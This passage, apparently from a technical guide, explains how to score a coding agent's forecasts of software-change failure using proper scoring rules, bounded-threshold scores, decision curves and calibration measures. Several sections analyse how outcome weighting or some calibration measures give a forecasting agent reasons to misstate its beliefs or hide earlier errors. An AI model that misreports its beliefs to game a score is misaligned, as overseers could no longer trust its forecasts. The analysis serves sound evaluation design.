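If reviews catch only 75% of faults, each one prevents less harm on average, and the threshold rises to 50/3,750, or about 1.3%.

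This rule assumes that the company can review every change above the threshold. If it has time for exactly 2,000 reviews a year, it should review the 2,000 changes with the highest predicted risk. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a fixed number of reviews, the total cost depends only on how many failures are among the reviewed changes. The ranking of the changes therefore determines the cost, whether or not the predictions are calibrated.

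### One forecast for users with different costs

Three teams at the company might all pay 50 dollars for a review but lose very different amounts in an incident:

| Team | Cost of an incident (dollars) | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 25,000 | 0.2% |
| Main product | 5,000 | 1% |
| Internal tools | 1,000 | 5% |

With a forecast of 2%, the payments and main product teams should review the change, and the internal tools team should merge it without review. The agent doesn't need to know any of these costs. If it raised the forecast to 10% because incidents can be serious, the internal tools team would do a review that isn't worth it, and the other two teams would still review the change.

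Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that if forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a user with no other information can't do better, for any decision, than to treat them as true probabilities. Only calibrated forecasts have this property for every decision.

Poor calibration can lead users to spend more on reviews than the reviews save. This happens with the agent that gives 20% to changes with a true risk of 4%, and 1% to changes with a true risk of 0.25%. If all 10,000 changes were to internal tools, the team would spend 100,000 dollars reviewing the 2,000 changes with a 20% forecast, and would prevent 80 incidents that would have cost 80,000 dollars. The team could eventually learn that "20%" means 4%, but every other team would have to learn it too.

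### A proper score as a sum of decision losses

To turn costs into a score, compare each decision with perfect foresight. Someone who knew the future would review only the changes that were going to fail. A needless review wastes $C$. A missed failure costs $L - C$ more than necessary, because preventing it would have cost $C$. Dividing by $L$ gives a loss of $c$ for a needless review and $1-c$ for a missed failure. At threshold $c$, the decision loss for a forecast $p$ and an outcome $y$ is

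$$S_c(p,y)=\begin{cases} c & \text{if } p>c \text{ and } y=0\\ 1-c & \text{if } p\le c \text{ and } y=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A score can add up these losses over all thresholds, giving each threshold a weight $w(c)$. If the change doesn't fail, the forecast has caused a needless review at every threshold below $p$. If it does fail, the forecast has caused a miss at every threshold from $p$ upwards:

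$$S(p,0)=\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad S(p,1)=\int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc$$

Any score of this kind is proper, meaning that the agent can never improve its expected score by misstating its belief. Suppose the agent believes the risk is $q$ but states a higher number $p$. A user whose threshold $c$ is between $q$ and $p$ now reviews the change when they shouldn't, and expects to lose $c-q$ more than necessary. Other users' decisions don't change. If the agent instead understates the risk, each user with a threshold between the two numbers expects to lose an extra $q-c$. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes, the score is strictly proper if the weight is positive at almost every threshold, because every misstatement then hurts some users whose thresholds have positive weight.

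Conversely, every proper score is a weighted sum of decision losses, apart from technical exceptions. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, found a way to generate a practically unlimited number of proper scores for exams in which students state a probability for each answer. Schervish showed in 1989 that the sum runs over decisions with different cost ratios. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares the result to the Fourier transform, which builds complicated functions out of simple waves.

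Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing which costs matter. Levinstein (2017) concludes in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right score for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face, and that any proper score could be right for somebody.

### The weights behind the Brier and log scores

If every threshold has the same weight, $w(c)=1$, the integrals give

$$S(p,0)=\frac{p^2}{2}, \qquad S(p,1)=\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

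This average loss is half the Brier score. Flores and colleagues state that it equals the whole Brier score, but their proof of a more general version shows that the score is twice the average loss. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) also gives half. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gets the whole Brier score by setting the two costs at $2c$ and $2(1-c)$. The factor never changes which agent scores better, but it matters when converting a score into money. The agent that always says 1% has a Brier score of 0.0099. If an incident costs 5,000 dollars and the cost of a review is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 5,000 dollars, the agent's forecasts cost about 25 dollars more per change than perfect foresight would. Without the factor of a half, the estimate would be 50 dollars.

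The log score comes from the weight $w(c)=\frac{1}{c(1-c)}$:

$$S(p,0)=\int_0^p \frac{dc}{1-c}=-\ln(1-p), \qquad S(p,1)=\int_p^1 \frac{dc}{c}=-\ln p$$

The log score's weight grows without limit towards 0% and 100%, and its total is infinite (*Every pooling rule has its world*, 2026). The range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to about 9% in the log score, but only about a ninth as much in the Brier score.

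Sorting changes by risk improved the Brier score so little because of these weights. For the agent that correctly gives 4% or 0.25%, thresholds above 4% account for 95% of the Brier score and 68% of the log score. At those thresholds the agent never recommends a review, so all 100 failures count as missed, just as they would with an agent that always gives 1%. Nobody at the company faces the decisions that most of these thresholds represent. A threshold of 50%, for example, would mean that a review costs half as much as an incident.

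Accuracy is the extreme case, because it puts all its weight on the 50% threshold, so a needless review counts as much as a missed incident. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers with two-class classifiers reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% reported a proper score.

### Net benefit and decision curves

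Medical researchers often look at one threshold at a time. Net benefit is the number of failures caught, minus a charge for needless reviews, divided by the number of cases:

$$\text{Net benefit}(c)=\frac{\text{failures reviewed}}{N}-\frac{\text{needless reviews}}{N}\times\frac{c}{1-c}$$

At a threshold of 1%, each needless review subtracts 1/99 of a caught failure, so 99 needless reviews cancel out one caught failure. The agent that sorts changes correctly has the main product team review 2,000 changes, 80 of which would have failed. Its net benefit per 10,000 changes is 80 − 1,920/99, or about 61. The forecasts are worth as much as catching 61 failures with no needless reviews.

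A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, along with the results of reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. The table gives four points on each curve, as caught failures per 10,000 changes:

| Policy | Threshold 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 80 | 50 | −102 | −421 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the agent that always says 1% | 80 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
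| Follow the agent that says 4% or 0.25% | 80 | 70 | 41 | 0 |
| Follow the agent that says 20% or 1% | 80 | 50 | 41 | −21 |

At 0.2%, every agent's forecasts lead to a review of every change, so the payments team gains nothing from the forecasts. At 2%, the agent that overstates risk is as good as the calibrated one, but at 5% it is worse than having no agent.

Net benefit and decision loss rank agents the same way at any single threshold. If $\pi$ is the base rate and $R(c)$ is the average decision loss at threshold $c$, net benefit equals $\pi - R(c)/(1-c)$.

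### The objection to the Brier score

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue that the Brier score can recommend the wrong test. In their example, a cancer has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, while missing the spread lets the cancer return. One test detects the spread in 95% of the patients who have it, but gives a positive result for half of those who don't. The other detects it in only 50%, but gives a false positive for just 5%.

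At a threshold of 5%, a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless operation. The more sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 there, against 0.098 for the other. Yet the less sensitive test has the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41. Part of that gap comes from reading a positive result as a forecast of 100% and a negative one as 0%. When Assel and colleagues instead used the actual frequency of disease after each result, the gap narrowed to 0.117 against 0.139, but the test that misses half the cases still had the better score. A model that understated risk also had a better Brier score than one that overstated it, although the second had the higher net benefit at 5%. Assel and Vickers (2025) make a similar case against the F score in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*.

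Flores and colleagues attribute such rankings to how the Brier score weights thresholds. It spreads its weight evenly from 0% to 100%, but a surgeon's threshold might be between 5% and 20% and would never be 70%. They keep the Brier score but narrow the range of thresholds. When they recalculated the table from the 2017 paper with only thresholds from 5% to 20%, the ranking of eight tests and models almost matched the ranking by net benefit at 5%. The exception was treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

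Their recalculation doesn't reproduce the original exactly. The model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than the one labelled as understating risk (0.17 against 0.15), whereas in the original it had the better score. In a simulation of a million cases, a truly calibrated model shouldn't score worse than another model that ranks patients identically. The mathematical link between the bounded score and net benefit doesn't depend on this table.

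### Scoring only the relevant thresholds

A bounded-threshold score sets the weight to zero outside a range from $a$ to $b$. For the company's three teams, the range is 0.2% to 5%. The calculation only requires clipping, which means raising any forecast below $a$ to $a$ and lowering any forecast above $b$ to $b$. The bounded Brier score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[(\text{clip}(p_i)-y_i)^2-(\text{clip}(y_i)-y_i)^2\right]$$

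The second term is the score of a perfect forecaster after the same clipping, so perfect forecasts still score zero. After a forecast of 4%, a failure adds $0.96^2-0.95^2=0.0191$ to the sum and a success adds $0.04^2-0.002^2=0.0016$. A forecast of 20% is clipped to 5%, so it adds 0 if the change fails and 0.0025 if it succeeds.

For the bounded log score, the penalty is $\ln\frac{b}{\text{clip}(p)}$ after a failure and $\ln\frac{1-a}{1-\text{clip}(p)}$ otherwise. (The formula that Flores and colleagues print has the opposite sign.) The bounded scores here are totals over the range rather than averages:

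| Agent | Brier, full | Brier, 0.2% to 5% | Log, full | Log, 0.2% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00087 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Always 0% | 0.0100 | 0.00094 | infinite | 0.032 |
| 4% or 0.25% | 0.0097 | 0.00065 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| 20% or 1% | 0.0148 | 0.00071 | 0.073 | 0.019 |

The agent that forecasts either 20% or 1% does worse than the constant 1% forecast on both full scores and better on both bounded scores. Its exaggerated 20% forecasts hurt it mostly at thresholds between 5% and 20%, and none of the teams has a threshold in that range.

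The calibrated sorting agent now beats the constant forecast by 26% on the Brier score instead of 2%, but only because bounding removed a large penalty that both agents shared. Both agents' forecasts already lie inside the range, so clipping doesn't change them, and the absolute difference between the two scores is exactly what it was before. The company still needs just as many failures to show that the difference is real.

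Dividing the bounded Brier score by $2(b-a)$ gives the average decision loss over the range. If an incident costs 5,000 dollars and the cost of a review is spread evenly between 10 and 250 dollars, the constant forecast costs the company about 454,000 dollars a year more than perfect foresight would, and the sorting agent costs it about 336,000 dollars more.

This conversion assumes a fixed incident cost, as Flores and colleagues acknowledge. The three teams instead have the same review cost but different incident costs, so the same decision loss represents 25 times as many dollars for the payments team as for the internal tools team. Multiplying the weight by $1/c$ corrects for this. For small thresholds, $1/c$ is almost the same as the log score's weight, so the bounded log score is the better choice for this company.

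### A model that is worst overall and best where it matters

Flores and colleagues tried bounded scores on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but experts disagree about the threshold: an older standard is 1.66%, and a US government task force recommends 3%. The comparison included two logistic regression models and two versions of XGBoost, a common machine learning method. One XGBoost version used an internal decision threshold of 2% during training.

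| Model | Log score, full | Log score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without breast density | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with breast density | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, modified for 2% | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

The modified model is clearly the worst on the full score and the best on the bounded one. The Brier score shows the same reversal. Flores and colleagues report that the ranking holds for moderately different ranges, but the modified model's losses rise steeply at higher thresholds.

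Judging by their size, the bounded scores also seem to be totals over the range. If so, treating every woman would have scored at most 0.0137, better than three of the four models. Only the modified model improves on this simple policy, and only slightly. An evaluator should therefore report the bounded scores of "review everything" and "review nothing" alongside those of the models.

### The price of a bounded score

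Bounded scores are proper but not strictly proper. With a range of 0.2% to 5%, an agent that believes a change has a 60% chance of failing gets the same score whether it says 60% or 5%. This makes no difference to the three teams, but it would matter if the company later added a slow manual audit that was worth doing only above a 30% risk, because the old scores would not show whether the agent's high forecasts could be trusted.

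The score also uses less information from each case. For the six-forecast agent, clipping raises the 0.05% and 0.1% forecasts to 0.2%. The agent understated the risk of its 4,000 safest changes fivefold, but the bounded score reflects only the gap between 0.2% and the observed failure rate of 0.25%.

A very narrow range can leave very few failures for comparing agents. If two agents' predictions fall on different sides of a 1% threshold for only 400 of the 10,000 changes, and 2% of those 400 fail, the comparison at that threshold is based on eight failures.

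The choice of range can also change which forecaster scores better. On the bounded log score, the agent that predicts 20% or 1% beats the constant forecast only if the range's upper limit is below about 10%. The company should therefore derive the range from its costs before anyone sees the scores, and report the full log score as well.

The company could use weights that rise and fall smoothly instead of a sharp cutoff. *Weighted Brier Score* proposes asymmetric weights from the beta family, proportional to $c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$. The resulting score can remain strictly proper, but Flores and colleagues object that experts who can name a plausible range often can't say how concentrated the weights should be within it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) instead fixes the costs and averages over possible base rates.

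*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies beta weights to AI agents' forecasts of success. It suggests emphasizing overconfidence by making $\alpha$ smaller relative to $\beta$, which moves weight to lower success thresholds. This company needs the opposite, an $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$, because its failure thresholds of 0.2% to 5% are success thresholds of 95% to 99.8%. Weighting thresholds also differs from weighting outcomes, which can reward an agent for misstating its beliefs.

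### When nobody knows the costs

A company that sells a coding agent may not know what an incident costs its customers. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, propose a worst-case measure that doesn't require this knowledge, the calibration decision loss. For a given decision, they calculate how much a user who trusts the forecasts would gain by replacing each one with the frequency of the event observed when that forecast was given. The calibration decision loss is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

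In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster says 40% on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change what they do. The miscalibration does make some other decisions worse, so the calibration decision loss is above zero. Hu and Wu prove that this loss always lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE.

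For an agent that gives every change a 0.2% chance of failure when the true rate is 1%, the loss is about 0.008, almost equal to its ECE. The loss is greatest for a user whose threshold for reviewing a change is just above 0.2%, close to the payments team's. That user skips a 50-dollar review that would have saved 250 dollars on average, and so loses an average of 200 dollars per change. The internal tools team loses nothing, since it wouldn't review a change at either 0.2% or 1%. The figure of 0.008 looks small only because Hu and Wu express the loss as a share of the largest amount at stake.

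The worst case can also be a decision that no user faces. For the agent that says 20% or 1%, a decision with a threshold just below 20% gives a loss of at least 0.04, but the largest loss among thresholds from 0.2% to 5% is only about 0.006. A company that knows roughly what its incidents cost should restrict the calculation to the thresholds those costs imply. Because the measure covers only miscalibration, the agent that always says 1% gets a loss of zero, the best possible score.

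Decisions change abruptly at a threshold, so tiny forecast errors can cause large losses. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who says 50.01% on days when it never rains and 49.99% on days when it always does. Changing each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make it calibrated, but anyone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day. The paper proposes adding a little random noise to the forecasts, which limits the possible loss.

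*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite sample is enough to estimate the worst case if any correction of the forecasts is allowed, because there are too many possible corrections to test. The problem becomes manageable if corrections must preserve the order of the forecasts. The paper also proves that the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which produces the CORP diagram, finds a single correction that does nearly as well as the best order-preserving one for every bounded proper score. The company could fit this correction to one year's outcomes, apply it to the next year's forecasts, and calculate how much each team would have saved.

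## Whether unequal costs justify leaving proper scoring rules

The threshold-weighted scores in the previous section account for unequal costs, and an agent still gets its best expected score by stating its true belief. Many teams that worry about missed failures lose that guarantee because they multiply the penalty when a failure occurs, evaluate only the cases where a failure occurred, or train on data in which failures are artificially common.

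### The case for leaving

A missed failure costs the main product team far more than a needless review, but the Brier score barely reflects this difference. Suppose that all 10,000 changes belong to this team, and that the agent starts predicting a 0.9% chance of failure for the 2,000 riskiest changes instead of the correct 4%. These changes now fall below the team's 1% review threshold, so nobody reviews them, and the company loses 300,000 dollars a year. The Brier score rises only from 0.0097 to 0.0099.

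Training can make this worse, because data and computing time are limited and training improves whatever affects the score most. Raising one forecast from 30% to its true risk of 50% reduces the total expected Brier penalty by 0.04, as much as raising 400 forecasts from 0% to their true risk of 1%.

The guarantee is also limited. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) points out that a proper score gives the true distribution the best expected score, but real forecasts rarely equal that distribution. If every available agent is somewhat wrong, and the company cares only about which changes its engineers review, it could reasonably prefer an agent that overestimates the risk of failure.

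All of this is true, but it only justifies choosing a different proper score. Buchweitz and colleagues show that common proper scores already penalize opposite errors unequally. For a bell-shaped forecast of a quantity, the log score penalizes half the true variance more than twice the true variance. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible cut-off for the quantity, does the opposite. The choice of score affected a ranking of Covid-19 forecasters, in which the one in sixth place on the log score came second on the CRPS.

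Failure forecasts show the same effect. If the true risk is 1%, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 2% four times as much as a forecast of 0.5%, and the log score penalizes it 1.6 times as much. Both scores favor the understatement, which is the opposite of what this company needs. Weighting each threshold $c$ by $1/c^2$, above a floor such as 0.01%, gives a proper score that penalizes the 0.5% forecast 1.6 times as much as the 2% forecast. The company can therefore favor caution without giving the agent a reason to misstate its beliefs.

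### Weighting by outcome

Outcome weighting multiplies a forecast's penalty by a factor $w$ if the change fails. Since a missed failure costs the main product team 99 times as much as a needless review, $w = 99$ seems natural. Suppose the agent believes the risk is $p$ and reports $q$. If $S_0$ is any proper score, the expected penalty is

$$wp\,S_0(q,1) + (1-p)\,S_0(q,0)$$

Dividing by $wp+1-p$, which doesn't depend on the report, gives the ordinary expected penalty of an agent whose belief is $wp/(wp+1-p)$. Because $S_0$ is proper, the best report is

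$$q = \frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

With $w = 99$, an agent that believes the risk is 1% does best by reporting 50%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general result that, for any weight that varies with the outcome, a forecaster does best by reporting the distribution it believes, multiplied by the weight and rescaled. Gneiting and Ranjan had published this result in 2011.

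The table shows the best report for each of the company's three teams, with weights calculated from their costs.

| True belief | Payments ($w=499$) | Main product ($w=99$) | Internal tools ($w=19$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| 1% | 83% | 50% | 16% |
| 5% | 96% | 84% | 50% |

Anyone who knows the weight can recover the belief:

$$p = \frac{q}{q+w(1-q)}$$

This is the same correction as for an enriched sample, because a weight of 99 has the same effect as including each failure 99 times. If the weight is the same for every change and the agent has responded to it fully, the company can recover the agent's belief exactly. But the company gains little from the weighting, since it could have asked for the belief directly.

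The correction becomes unreliable when the weights vary. In the table, a report of 50% can mean a risk of 0.2%, 1% or 5%, depending on the team. If the log doesn't record which weight applied, nobody can convert the reports back, and a reliability diagram that pools them is meaningless.

A reader who doesn't know about the weight will be badly misled. The agent would now report about 80% instead of the correct 4%, and about 20% instead of the correct 0.25%. Its reports would add up to 3,200 incidents a year, although only 100 occur.

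The company can also count the costs twice, once in the score and again in the threshold. If the main product team reviews every change whose reported probability is above 1%, it will review all 10,000, because even the safe group's is 20%. The reviews cost 500,000 dollars, as much as the incidents they prevent would have, so the company saves nothing. With the original forecasts, the team would have reviewed 2,000 changes and saved 300,000 dollars after paying for the reviews.

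If the agent never responded to the weight, undoing it causes a different error, turning an honest forecast of 1% into 0.01%. Weighted training doesn't always change forecasts as much as the formula predicts, so the company has to check the corrected forecasts against real outcomes.

### Scoring only the cases that failed

If successes have a weight of zero, the best report is always 100%. Few people would choose this rule deliberately, but people apply it informally whenever they check only what each agent forecast for the changes that caused incidents. On the 100 failures, the agent that says 20% or 1% has an average log penalty of 2.2, while the calibrated agent that says 4% or 0.25% has 3.8, so the agent that exaggerates looks much better. Over all 10,000 changes, the calibrated agent has the lower average penalty, at 0.048 compared with 0.073.

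Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasters only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. One of their examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official in 2012 for failing to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

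They demonstrate the dilemma with 10,000 simulated observations, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise with twice that part's variance. One forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. The other, the "extremist", always adds 2.5 to it.

| Mean squared error | All observations | Largest 5% of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who reports the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
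| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times as large overall, yet smaller on the extreme observations. The same reversal occurs under the log score when both forecasters give full probability distributions. It disappears if the predictable part is large enough compared with the noise. Rare software failures are hard to predict, so the company should expect to face the dilemma.

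A proper score that concentrates on high values avoids this problem. When Lerch and colleagues restricted the CRPS to cut-offs above 1.64, which only 5% of observations exceed, the honest forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. This version works because it still penalizes forecasts of extreme values that never occur.

The company can also select cases by their forecasts. For example, it can check calibration on only the changes that the agent gave more than a 2% chance of failure, because a calibrated agent remains calibrated in that group. It can't check calibration on only the changes that failed. Listing each incident next to its forecast, as suggested earlier for very small samples, helps engineers investigate, but they can't use the list to tell which agent is better.

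Evaluating forecasts only when an extreme event has occurred is still a common mistake. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) names two studies, from 2024 and 2026, that did this. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) recommends threshold-weighted proper scores instead.

Lerch and colleagues found little sign that emphasizing rare cases makes it easier to tell two forecasters apart. They compared a correct bell-shaped forecast with one that had heavier tails, using samples in which only about five observations fell in the region of interest. When that region was far out in the tail, the ordinary log score detected the difference much more often than scores that concentrated on the tail. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests, helps explain this result. It shows that the most powerful test between two fully specified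 forecasts compares the probabilities they gave to the data, as the difference in log scores does. The simulation favored the log score because one of the two forecasts was exactly right, but it gives the company no reason to think that weighting can make up for a shortage of failures.

### Rebalancing the training data

Some teams keep the same score but change the training data so that failures are as common as successes. They can duplicate the failures (oversampling), discard most of the successes (undersampling), or use SMOTE, which creates artificial failures by interpolating between real ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counted 34,416 works that cite the original SMOTE paper. It also examined 71 empirical studies of methods for imbalanced data, and none reported a measure of calibration.

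The usual justification for balancing is that a model with so few failures to learn from will otherwise ignore them. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested this on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and on data balanced in each of the three ways. None of the methods reliably improved the AUROC, which fell by a median of 0.002 to 0.01. The Brier score worsened by a median of 0.03 to 0.08.

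One of their datasets comes close to a direct test of the outcome-weighting formula. In it, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, so duplicating those cases until they made up half the data is equivalent to $w = 24$. Under the formula, the predicted odds should be 24 times too high, which is a calibration intercept of $-\ln 24 = -3.18$. The intercept of an XGBoost model fell from −0.20 to −3.27. Its AUROC stayed at 0.83, while its Brier score rose from 0.027 to 0.162.

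In the one case where balancing clearly improved discrimination, it still made the forecasts worse. With 3.7 million blood-glucose measurements from intensive care, undersampling raised the AUROC of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.91, but it also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found the greatest damage to calibration in a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one. Undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mostly to the size of the remaining training set, about 50 cases, because another model trained on a balanced random sample of that size had an ECE of 0.397. But that sample was balanced too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. A model that learned nothing from a balanced sample would predict 50% every time, which alone would give an ECE of about 0.49.

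Recalibrating on data with the real base rate can correct much of the miscalibration that resampling causes. Averaged over five datasets, the SMOTE models had an ECE of 0.061. Platt scaling, a form of the logistic recalibration described earlier, reduced this to 0.021, and isotonic regression, which uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, reduced it to 0.025. The models trained without resampling had an ECE of 0.052, but Liu didn't recalibrate them, so we can't tell from these results whether SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone. SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, but after Platt scaling it fell to 0.848, partly because Liu had held back 30% of the training data for recalibration.

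Recalibration doesn't always correct the forecasts, as Carriero and colleagues found in 2025 simulations cited by Intharah and colleagues. The simple odds correction is even less dependable for SMOTE. In Liu's tests with gradient boosting, it raised the ECE from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. The odds correction probably failed because it accounts only for failures being more common in the training data, but SMOTE also changes what the failures look like.

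Class weights, which multiply the training penalty for rare cases without changing the data, had surprisingly little effect. On the dataset with the 70-to-1 ratio, the ECE rose only from 0.008 to 0.009. If the models had responded fully to a weight of 70, their forecasts would have been far too high. Because they did not, dividing their odds by 70 would have introduced a large error instead of removing one.

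Moving the decision threshold is simpler. In a benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, random forests and gradient boosting balanced missed cases against false alarms better with a tuned threshold and no resampling than with SMOTE. Their Brier scores were also better without SMOTE.

If balancing does help an agent rank its changes, the company can keep it and recalibrate the forecasts on ordinary changes. Holding back 30 of the year's 100 failures for this would leave the overall level of risk uncertain by a factor of about 1.4. All the evidence above comes from models of tabular data, and results for language-model agents may differ. (The next section covers a study that compared rewards for training agents.)

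### Scoring at a single threshold

The decision loss at one threshold is proper but, like a bounded-threshold score, it doesn't penalize every misstatement. At the main product team's threshold of 1%, the agent that says 20% or 1% scores the same as the calibrated one that says 4% or 0.25%. If the threshold rose to 5%, the first agent's exaggerated forecasts would cost the team money.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, show how much scoring at a single cut-off can miss. They asked language models to forecast quantities such as population and territory in a simulated strategy game. They scored the same forecasts with a Brier score for whether the quantity would pass a single conventional cut-off, and with the CRPS, which covers all cut-offs. For quantities that could collapse, at the longest horizon, models with greater general capability tended to be more accurate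 on the Brier score (rank correlation +0.50) but less accurate on the CRPS (−0.50).

The more capable models detected growth but extrapolated it too far. Their 90th percentiles rose with the trend, so they were much too high when growth stopped. In one forecast of Brazilian hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6's response included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but its medians still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high. A question about whether prices will pass a moderate level can't reveal an error like this.

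Merrill and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect in real epidemics. Across 1,339 series of US measles cases between 1928 and 1962, more capable models did worse on the CRPS at 20 weeks (correlation −0.41), while the Brier score was almost unrelated to capability. The measles data therefore did not show the full reversal seen in the game.

Their cut-offs apply to the quantity being forecast, while the company's decision threshold applies to a probability. The closest parallel for the company would be an agent that forecasts how many minutes of downtime a change will cause. A score for "more than zero minutes" would not show whether the agent expected ten minutes or ten days. The CRPS isn't automatically the right choice either, because it measures errors in the units of the quantity, so a few enormous overestimates can dominate the average.

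### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

Rewarding the agent for good calibration alone, to avoid the question of costs, also gives it reasons to misreport. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never worsens ECE or the other established measures it examines, whatever the outcomes. The small advantage of the constant 1% forecast on ECE, described earlier, therefore extends to these other measures.

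If outcomes arrive while the agent is still forecasting, it can also hide past errors. Suppose it has given 1,000 changes a 1% chance of failure and 15 have failed. It then gives 1% to another 500 changes that it believes are almost riskless, and none of them fails. The group now has 15 failures in 1,500 changes, exactly 1%, but the agent has deliberately misstated the risk of 500 changes. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts can rule out every gain of this kind. It also shows that the possible gain can be made extremely small, partly by adding a lightly weighted Brier score. A proper score used by itself removes the incentive, because it judges each forecast separately and later forecasts can't make up for an earlier error.

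*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) describes a third kind of misreporting, in which the forecaster exaggerates its uncertainty. The paper examines U-calibration, which measures how much worse any user could do by following the forecasts than by acting on the best constant forecast. In its example, half of the events have a 20% probability and the other half 80%. An honest forecaster gets a penalty because the observed frequencies differ slightly from 20% and 80% by chance. A forecaster who says 40% and 60% gets almost none, because chance is very unlikely to move the frequencies that far. A user who acts when the forecast exceeds 30% would then wrongly act on the 20% events, but U-calibration doesn't count this mistake because the best constant forecast, about 50%, would have caused it too.

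Qiao and Zhao prove that protecting every user must conflict somewhat with rewarding honesty, although the conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities vary slightly at random. They instead propose averaging, over random subsets of the cases, the greatest distance from zero on the plot of cumulative differences described earlier. When outcomes are independent, misreporting can improve this measure by at most a constant factor.

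For forecasts that the company scores all at once, Hartline and colleagues found a way to remove the incentive completely. They add up the errors in each bin $b$, square each total, and don't divide by the size of the bin:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_b\left(\sum_{i\in b}(p_i-y_i)\right)^2$$

If the forecasts are the true probabilities and outcomes are independent, the expected square in each bin is the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$. The total therefore doesn't depend on how the forecasts are binned, and the agent can't gain by moving changes from one bin to another. Equal-count bins work if the evaluator breaks ties at random. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to forecasts with several possible outcomes and warns that scoring only the agent's confidence in its top choice restores the incentive to misreport.

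Hartline and colleagues prefer two bins with a boundary drawn at random between 0% and 100%, averaged over all possible boundaries. This works poorly for rare failures. If every forecast is below 5%, at least 95% of the boundaries put all the changes in one bin, and the measure mostly tests whether the forecasts get the total number of failures right. Drawing the boundary on a logarithmic scale would help and would keep the guarantee, but the agent that always says 1% would still have an expected score only about 2% worse than the agent that correctly says 4% or 0.25%. The measure wouldn't reward misreporting, but it would give agents little reward for telling changes apart, so the company still needs a proper score.

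### Which score suits which use

If the costs are known and fixed, the company should ask for the agent's true belief and apply the decision threshold afterwards. The main score can be the decision loss at that threshold, since it measures exactly the costs the company incurs. The company should also report the log score, because costs that look fixed can change when it hires engineers or moves a service to new customers. Outcome weighting adds no useful information here, and someone may misread the resulting score.

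A bounded-threshold score is the better choice if the company knows only a range of costs, as with its three teams, whose thresholds run from 0.2% to 5%.

A company that sells its agent to customers whose costs it doesn't know has the weakest case for leaving proper scoring rules. Its customers will act on forecasts at different thresholds, and none of them could correct an inflated forecast without knowing the weight that inflated it. The log score with a floor remains the default for such a company.

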